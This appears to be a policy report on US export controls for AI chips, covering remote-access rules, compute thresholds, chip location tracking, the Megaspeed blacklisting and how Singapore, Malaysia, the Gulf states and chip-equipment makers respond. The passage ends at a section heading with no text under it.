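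Officers could sometimes avoid that argument by citing an ordinary customs offence. In August 2003, Taiwanese officials used a technical customs violation to board a North Korean freighter in port, and then seized 158 barrels of a chemical that can be used to make chemical weapons. American officials compared this to stopping a suspect's car for a broken tail light. If a trader declared AI servers as cheaper computers, officers could detain the shipment for the false declaration without taking a position on American policy. A careful trader would describe the servers correctly and lie only about who would use them. Customs could act on that lie only in a country that required exporters to name the final user.

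## How AI chips differ from machine tools and centrifuge parts

A smuggler can carry an AI chip in one hand, whereas each of the four large milling machines that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union weighed, according to King's College London, over 220 tonnes.

Size is only one of the differences between machine tools, centrifuge parts and AI chips that affect how much a third country can help:

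| Property | Toshiba's large milling machines | Khan's centrifuge parts | AI chips | Controlling chips through third countries is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Two storeys high | Five shipping containers held about 25,000 | One fits in a hand; 72 fill a rack the size of a tall cupboard | Harder |
| Units that matter | Four | About a million, for 10,000 centrifuges | A few hundred to reach the US limit on rented computing power; over 100,000 in the largest clusters | Harder for small batches, easier for the largest sites |
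| Makers | Toolmakers in several allied countries | About half a dozen workshops | A few designers, mostly American | Easier |
| Civilian demand | Small | Almost none | $107.6 billion in one quarter for Nvidia alone | Harder |
| Useful life | Probably decades | Years, with spare parts | Several years, but newer chips soon outperform them | Easier |
| Servicing | Five-year contract with the sellers | Spare parts from a workshop in Libya | Little from the maker except software | Harder |
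| Foreign availability | Comparable French machines | Few sellers outside the network | Chinese chips, which do not yet replace Nvidia's | Easier for now |

### Many weak chips can replace a few strong ones

Weaker AI chips can be combined to match the power of stronger ones, whereas a Soviet shipyard could not cut a propeller that needed a nine-axis machine by putting several two-axis machines side by side. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, calculates that a training cluster of B30As, a weaker version of Nvidia's leading B300 chip, would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. Limiting the power of each chip therefore does little to limit a buyer's total computing power. The controlling state also has to know how many chips each buyer has, including those held through other companies.

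Few companies design AI chips, which makes export controls on them easier to enforce. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Nvidia's Blackwell family made up half the peak computing capacity of all AI chips sold by mid-2026. Washington can reach most of the supply by regulating a few American firms. Those firms know their first customers but may know little about later buyers. Chinese companies also make AI chips, but Chinese buyers still go to considerable trouble to obtain or rent Nvidia's, which suggests that the domestic chips are not yet a full substitute.

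Civilian demand makes controls on AI chips harder to enforce. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 were more than 6,000 times the price of the four Toshiba machines, before adjusting for inflation (sales figure from Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026). A customs service that stopped every crate of AI chips would hurt an industry its own government wants.

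### Chips lose value as others buy more

Old chips can stay useful for years. Nvidia began shipping the H100, part of its Hopper generation, in 2022. According to Observer, the company said in November 2026 that customers renewing long rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

But a company competing in AI needs a lot of computing power compared with its rivals, whose stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the peak capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, a smuggled stock equal to 1 per cent of the world's capacity would make up about 0.4 per cent a year later and 0.15 per cent after two years. Growth may well slow, but a company relying on smuggled chips would still have to keep buying them to keep up.

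Each new purchase gives the controlling state another chance to catch the buyer. The propeller machines offered few such chances, though the allies could refuse to service them. Withholding service would hurt an AI data centre less, because its own technicians can replace failed equipment. Seizing the chips would not undo all the harm either, since any model already trained on them could run elsewhere.

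### Serving a rival without crossing a border

A Chinese company can rent AI chips in Malaysia, send its data and receive its trained model over the internet. The chips never move, so an officer who inspected them would find them all where the buyer had promised. By contrast, if the Soviet navy had rented time on a milling machine in Japan, it would still have had to ship the finished propellers to Leningrad, and customs officers could have seen them.

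*Remote access* means using chips in another company's data centre without taking possession of them. It has no close Cold War equivalent, and American export law, which regulates transfers of goods and technology, did not clearly cover it. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its rules because the seller sent the user no goods, software or technology. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the policy change in November 2026. Before then, companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

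Renting has advantages for the state imposing export controls. A data centre is a large investment with a fixed address, so it cannot disappear as easily as a front company, and its owner will probably want more American chips. The owner can also cut off a customer within minutes. But these advantages depend on the owner knowing who the customer is, and a shell company can rent chips for someone else, much as Hong Kong's post-box firms once hid the real buyers of computers.

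### How many chips the American limit allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China or certain other countries a "significant volume" of computing power. The limit is 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

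Total processing performance (TPP) measures the computing power of one chip. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. AI chips run faster on shorter numbers, which are less precise, and multiplying by the length makes the speeds comparable. If a chip can work at several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

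For a worked example, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 153 per cent more than the H100. That implies a speed of about 988 trillion for the H100.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP (speed × 16) | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 988 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
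| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 333 |
| Blackwell chip in the GB200 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 300 |

The H100 result is close to TechCrunch's estimate of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are faster, so fewer of them would reach the limit.

Three hundred GB200 chips fill just over four racks. By comparison, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI was approaching 1.44 million AI chips in September 2026, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). A limit this low leaves little room for training advanced models, but it also means officials have to look for a few racks in a building that may hold hundreds.

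The rule adds up chips across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres. An inspector at one site may therefore see only some of the chips a customer is using.

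### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Unlike a Cold War milling machine, an AI chip can report its location if its maker gives it a way to identify itself and its owner connects it to the internet.

A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each thousandth of a second the round trip takes.

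If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and rarely take the shortest route. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might therefore seem much farther from Singapore than it is. Measuring from several places narrows the area, but probably not enough to distinguish northern Vietnam from the Chinese side of the border.

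A smuggler cannot make a distant chip respond faster, but if the chip protects its secret key badly, the smuggler could copy the key and have another device in Malaysia respond instead. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, or it may just be in a warehouse or switched off. Even then, officials would know which chip to ask about and who first bought it.

That would improve on how some missing chips have been found. Berlinski, in *The Serial Number*, relays a Bloomberg report that a Shanghai company offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a $14 million loan and wrote the rack's serial number on the application. Regular signals might have shown much earlier that the rack had gone missing.

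The method does not show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia that a company in Shanghai uses all day would pass every test. To detect this, officials would need the data centre's customer records, or software on the chip that reported what it was doing. Customers with trade secrets would resist such software.

### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress on tracking is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill before the act could become law,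 but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of location signals, and could accept checks that companies already make. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an operator could rearrange its chips before the auditors came. The objection is sound. A Swedish inspector who came every year in the 1980s was looking for a particular computer, whereas auditors might have to count thousands of identical chips, and an owner could borrow chips for the day to make up the count.

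The chip industry has reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its later actions support his account. Days before Scott's approval, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track their processors' location for US government audits. That should help track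 chips held by customers who want to stay on good terms with Nvidia, but smugglers who buy from a reseller may never install the software.

### Too few inspectors

Without such signals, inspectors have to visit sites in person. In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and one covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. An officer who inspected two sites a week would see about a hundred a year. The number of sites worth inspecting is hard to estimate, because an operator can reach the American limit with a few racks in an ordinary data centre.

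A thorough visit would also take far longer than a look at one computer. At one serial number a minute, an officer would need about ten months of full-time work to check 100,000 chips. In practice, officers would have to check a sample or trust the operator's own inventory.

Hiring more officers would help, but Washington could also share inspections with host states or private auditors. A host state could inspect chips itself, as Sweden did with American computers, if it saw a reason to. The United States already relies on private laboratories to test samples of the chips it licenses for China before export, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But those laboratories work in the United States, while auditors in Malaysia would need the data centre to let them in, and probably the Malaysian government's support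 if the data centre refused.

### Should governments treat AI compute like nuclear goods?

Some supporters of tighter controls want Washington to treat advanced chips much more like weapons. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block individual chip exports. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, compared the bill to the limits on foreign sales of military equipment and said chips were about "the future of military warfare", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). BIS has made the related argument that computing power can be used to train models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

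AI programmes also resemble nuclear programmes in needing specialised equipment that few firms can supply. A large AI data centre, like an enrichment plant, is hard to hide because of its size and power supply. Inspectors could borrow nuclear methods, such as keeping an inventory of every item and visiting at short notice.

Inspectors can learn less from AI chips than from an enrichment plant. They can test the plant for traces of uranium and tell how highly enriched it is, but training a model leaves no comparable trace on a chip. The same chips can also run the systems that online shops use to recommend products, which the November rule exempts. A bomb requires a minimum amount of nuclear material, but computing power has no similar threshold. A company with half the chips can often do the same job in about twice the time, so any limit is partly arbitrary.

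The politics differ even more. Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of its members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. When American officials asked a government to stop centrifuge parts bound for Libya, they could appeal to a rule that Libya had accepted. No treaty bars a country from owning AI chips. The United States has vast numbers of them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants the world to adopt American technology.

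The United States has also allowed sales to China of some chips that it asks other countries to withhold. Since January 2026 it has considered licences to export the H200, a Hopper chip, from the United States to China case by case. The same rule kept a presumption of refusal for H200s re-exported to China from other countries. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to October, though it has since said it has stopped selling licensed H200s there. Direct exports come with conditions and testing, which is a reason to treat them differently, but a Malaysian minister could fairly ask why the United States considers the same chip a security threat when it is sold to China from Malaysia.

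Governments also had to build the norm against nuclear weapons through negotiation, but they had seen what the weapons did to two cities, and countries that gave up the bomb could still have nuclear power. Governments have no agreed example of harm from AI chips, and many see having their own computing power as necessary for their economies. For now, a request to withhold chips from China resembles CoCom's request to withhold machine tools from the Soviet Union, because the goods are lawful for almost all buyers and the other government has to agree that this one is dangerous.

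## Pressing countries where AI chips are resold or hosted

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration required exporters to get a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to almost any country. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and took eighteen months to replace it. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, adds licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and restricts data centres anywhere abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

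### From a worldwide rule to a narrower one

The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule was meant to spread American AI to trusted users while keeping it from rivals. It sorted countries into three tiers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). The closest allies faced few limits, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost nothing. Most of the world, including Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states, was in between.

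A customer in the middle tier could receive about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Companies that wanted more could apply for vetting. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that vetted companies from the United States and certain allies could build data centres in most countries under a single authorization. Companies from most other countries could get authorization only for specified locations.

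Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which chip companies and friendly governments had protested.

The announcement left exporters unsure about an older requirement. Since November 2023 they had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to its office in another country, such as Singapore. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed part of this requirement, so some exporters asked whether it had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. In the year between the announcement and the guidance, some exporters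 may have misread the law in good faith, and others may have taken advantage of the confusion.

The guidance covered chips sold to Chinese-owned companies abroad. It did not mention chips that a Malaysian company owned and rented to a Chinese one, although that business had grown quickly. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of advanced chips, and National Law Review attributes this largely to Chinese demand for rented computing power.

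### Licences for five countries

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any of the five countries. Companies in those countries also need a licence to transfer the chips domestically. The requirement already applied to about 40 other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS can add more.

BIS decides each application on its merits. It considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement (National Law Review 2026). A government that improves its controls can therefore hope for quicker or more generous licensing, much as neutral countries could under section 5(k) in the 1980s. But these five countries could buy most of the same chips without a licence until November, so the United States is offering to loosen a restriction it has only just imposed.

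Buyers with headquarters in the United States, or with an American parent company, are exempt from the licence requirement. Their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report listing the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption has a security rationale, because American investigators can demand records far more easily from a head office in Seattle than from one in Kuala Lumpur. But it also gives American firms the kind of commercial advantage that CoCom's members suspected Washington of seeking.

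BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists possible consequences, including restrictions on the country's exports to the United States, a lower status under American export rules and listings of individual companies. In 2007 the United Arab Emirates responded to a similar threat by adopting an export control law within months. Washington had not yet penalized the Emirates, whereas the five countries already face part of the penalty and may be more interested in how to get the licence requirement lifted.

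### The control on data centres

The other main part of the rule applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than the American limit, which is equivalent to a few hundred advanced chips. That is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let an ordinary customer buy each year without a licence.

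A supplier cannot avoid the requirement by failing to ask questions. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from another country that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

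This puts much of the work on Nvidia and the server makers, which have far more contact with data centres than BIS's few officers abroad do. It requires no help from the host government. But a supplier mostly sees the documents the data centre gives it, and the data centre mostly sees the ones its customers provide, so a shell company with a plausible owner could get past both.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Shipments of chips already in transit on 19 November can still go ahead under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

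### Whether BIS has the authority

It is unclear whether American export law, which covers transfers of goods and technology, lets BIS control a service that a Malaysian company provides from Malaysia. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority over cloud services. Congress has not passed it, and WilmerHale observes that BIS seemed to think it needed the bill. A court could take that as an admission that BIS lacks the authority now, although agencies also ask for new laws just to remove doubt.

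BIS avoids the problem by treating a change in use as a transfer. Under the rule, a data centre in Malaysia that starts serving a Chinese company above the limit has made an "in-country transfer" of its chips, even though they have not moved or changed owner. BIS has a stronger claim over new shipments, because it has long required licences for goods that an exporter knows are meant for a forbidden use. Its claim is weakest for chips that a foreign company imported lawfully years ago. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

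The 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now also says that the rule always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claim about earlier data centres contestable, and National Law Review mocks it as retroactive. The critics have the better argument, because the claim contradicts BIS's earlier advice on renting out computing capacity, and the May 2026 guidance discussed Chinese buyers abroad without mentioning remote users.

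A foreign court might reject the American claim, as a Dutch court did during the pipeline dispute. But a data centre that won such a case would still need new chips from American companies, and BIS could refuse to license the exports. Most operators will probably comply for that reason.

Banks have already begun to press companies that plan to host or rent out the chips. The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Zankore, an Indonesian company that plans to rent out Nvidia chips, signed a loan agreement for up to $3.1 billion in September. After the rule took effect, its lenders asked whether it could legally bring the chips to Indonesia and rent them out. Efforts to bring more banks into the loan stalled, and Zankore had not drawn any of it. Lenders also asked whether another company needed an American licence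 for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. South Korea is not one of the five countries, so the control on data centres is affecting projects outside South-East Asia.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, was a major buyer of Nvidia's chips and an official Nvidia partner. In 2024, American authorities began investigating whether it had diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls.

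In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). That month, American and Singaporean officials also carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, according to the news-summary site AiSeek in *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). The US Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the American and Singaporean investigations were both still under way in late November 2026.

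On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List:

| Country | Companies listed |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions |
| Malaysia | Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

Officials will by default refuse any licence to supply these companies. The notice cites a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the notice does not say a diversion took place.

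A committee of officials from several departments decides whom to add to the Entity List, and it does not need evidence that would convince a jury. The United States can therefore act on what the CIA's retrospective on Toshiba called an intelligence case while prosecutors are still trying to build a legal one. The list helps Singapore less, because its prosecutors cannot charge a company merely for posing a risk.

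The weaker standard also makes a mistaken listing more likely. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that owns Apex, says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is an error, and plans to challenge the decision by every legal means available. According to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*, Apex had financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral. Lending to a company that owns chips is not diversion, but a lender can gain control of the business if the borrower defaults, which may be part of what concerned the committee.

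Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the government listed it. Megaspeed must have known about the investigation once officials had interviewed its chief executive, so fear of alerting the company cannot explain much of the delay. British and American intelligence had held back for that reason with Khan's network. Senator Pete Ricketts demanded to know why the Commerce Department had taken so long, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also complained publicly.

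Relations with China may be a better explanation. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, another Reuters report, says the department had listed no new companies since October 2025. The administration was trying to avoid raising tensions with Beijing and had held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

Critics also questioned how much the listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that it lacks the footnote that usually extends such a ban to foreign-made goods containing American technology. The omission could matter a great deal because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that sending any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever it was made. BIS is probably right about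 advanced chips, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. McGuire's objection may still hold for less advanced foreign-made equipment.

### Singapore: help with checks, but no American rules

Singapore's government says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it will help with checks and investigations. On 16 November 2026, after Washington announced the new rule, the government said it did not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government was also discussing the details with American officials.

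In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. A minister told reporters that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and that the case involved about $390 million. Because the charge was fraud, prosecutors did not have to prove a breach of American export rules. Norway took a similar approach in 1987, when it charged Kongsberg's salesman with giving false information to the Norwegian trade ministry.

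Fraud charges require a lie, so they do not cover a company in Singapore that openly rents chips to a Chinese customer. The government has not said that it will treat such rentals as an offence. It has commercial reasons to be careful, because South-East Asia has attracted billions of dollars in pledged investment from both American and Chinese technology companies (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). But Singapore also depends on foreign companies trusting its courts and ports. Experts told CNA that the American restrictions could damage the region's reputation (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, 2026). That risk gives the government its own reason to act against dishonest traders.

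### Malaysia: a permit rule without a list of importers

Malaysia's law goes further. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for the export, transit or trans-shipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin, and traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule is based on the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, so Malaysian customs can now hold a shipment of AI servers under domestic law, which it could not do with Khan's centrifuge parts.

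But officials need to know where the chips are to notice that a shipment lacks a permit. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of the companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. His ministry wanted to record who had the equipment and check whether anyone later shipped it elsewhere. In November he had also said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

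In principle, BIS could easily meet Johari's request, because the November rule gives it nearly everything he asked for, through licence applications for local buyers and monthly reports on American ones. BIS would have to protect companies' commercial secrets, but it could at least give Malaysian customs the importers' names and the number of chips. For now, Malaysia is trying to police AI chips with less information than CoCom members got from import certificates.

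Better records would help Malaysia catch resale, but its permit rule doesn't apply to renting, because the chips stay in the country. Johari told data-centre operators to go ahead with their projects and said the American restrictions affected only the most advanced chips. He was willing to help track equipment but did not suggest that Malaysia would stop its data centres from serving Chinese customers.

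### Chips for safeguards in the Gulf

The United States has mostly bargained with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, including protections against diversion, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

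In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met American security and reporting requirements. That many chips would have more than 150 times the computing power that a data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence, based on National Law Review's figures for the chip.

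In July 2026, the Commerce Department gave the Emirates a further concession by making it possible for their government to obtain many sensitive technologies, including AI chips, without a licence (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). However, Holland & Knight reports that the November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to the Emirates unless all parties to the transaction have prior approval. The two measures are consistent if Washington trusts certain Emirati institutions more than it trusts the country's traders.

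That distinction would be sensible, because a large data centre run by a state-backed company is much easier to watch than the small trading firms that Iranian buyers used in Dubai, and the company has a lot to lose if Washington stops the next delivery. The United States also secured its conditions before it approved the chips, whereas in South-East Asia it is trying to impose them on hundreds of existing sites.

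The Emirates were slow to carry out their 2007 export control law, which is a reason to be cautious about their promises on AI chips. They may keep these promises better, particularly if Washington releases the chips in batches and inspects each site before approving more. But the administration also wanted Gulf investment and large orders for American companies, and withholding a batch would put both at risk.

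Malaysian and Indonesian companies have no comparable agreement, so their governments could reasonably conclude that Washington rewards countries with a lot of money to invest and restricts those without it.

### Selling to China while restricting others

Licensing chip sales to China is the hardest American policy to explain to a host state. Washington reportedly licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them were H200s, they would provide more than a thousand times the computing power that the November rule lets a foreign data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Companies do not always use their licences, so the number delivered may be much lower.

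These licences come with conditions. Under the January 2026 rule, for each chip, a supplier can ship to China at most half of what it has shipped to American users (Federal Register, 2026). The Chinese buyer must check its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must certify that there are enough chips for American buyers (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). At the same time, the United States raised tariffs on this class of chips (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

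A Chinese company's options in December 2026 depended on where the chips were and how it obtained them:

| What the company wants to do | What American rules require |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s from the United States | A licence, which officials consider case by case |
| Buy H200s re-exported from Malaysia | A licence, which officials presume they should refuse |
| Buy advanced chips through a subsidiary in Singapore | A licence |
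| Rent computing power in Malaysia above the limit | A licence for the data centre or its supplier, considered case by case |
| Rent computing power in the United States | No licence under the November rule |

The last row follows from the wording of the rule, which covers only chips that have left the United States. National Law Review points out that the rule therefore does not apply to data centres inside the country. American officials can investigate those more easily, but a Malaysian operator could still lose a Chinese customer to a competitor in Texas.

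Washington has been inconsistent about Chinese companies' subsidiaries too. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on listed companies to many of their affiliates, which would have made it harder to trade through an unlisted subsidiary. Six weeks later it suspended the change until November 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) reports that Washington has since extended the suspension. Officials therefore still have to name companies one by one, as they did with Megaspeed and the six others. Yet under the November rule they expect a data centre in Thailand to find out who ultimately owns each of its customers.

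American officials can defend some of these differences. When a sale is licensed, they know who has the chips and how many, which they don't know when chips are smuggled. The H200 is also an older chip, and buyers who smuggle or rent can get newer ones. Washington can therefore argue that it wants to decide which chips China gets, and that diversion prevents it from doing so.

That is a coherent policy for the United States, but it gives other governments little reason to help. Malaysia has much the same complaint that European governments had in 1982 about American grain sales to the Soviet Union. Malaysian officials may cooperate because they want American chips or because smuggling embarrasses them, but Washington has made it hard to persuade them that the chips are too dangerous for China to have.

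## Pressing countries that make chips and chip-making equipment

A Chinese company that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips can turn to chips made in China, such as Huawei's Ascend series. But the Chinese factories that make them depend on machines from a few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines add or etch away material. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, so more transistors fit on a chip. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML also makes most of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Nikon of Japan makes some. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, competes with American firms to sell machines for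 the other steps.

TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, from its customers' designs. Samsung and SK Hynix, in South Korea, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies AI chips with data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. After American lobbying, it did not renew an export licence, so it never had to announce a ban.

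In October 2022 the United States restricted what its own equipment makers could sell to advanced Chinese chip factories. Unless the Netherlands and Japan imposed similar restrictions, Chinese buyers could turn to the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it, much as CoCom's members had kept their dealings quiet. That July, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment. The Dutch did the same in September for the more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print chip patterns through a film of water. Neither government named China as the target.

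In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over sales of two older models of ASML's chip-making machines to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government accepted the restriction without accepting the American claim by putting those models under its own licensing, so that ASML would apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

Chinese companies used these years to stock up on chip-making equipment. They accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese factories had at least 340 DUV machines by late 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

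Chip-making machines need spare parts, software updates and engineers. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for machines the companies could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American firms therefore lose work to foreign competitors, and the Chinese factories keep running. Withholding service is one of the few ways to reduce the value of equipment a rival already owns.

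### How an American rule applies to a foreign machine

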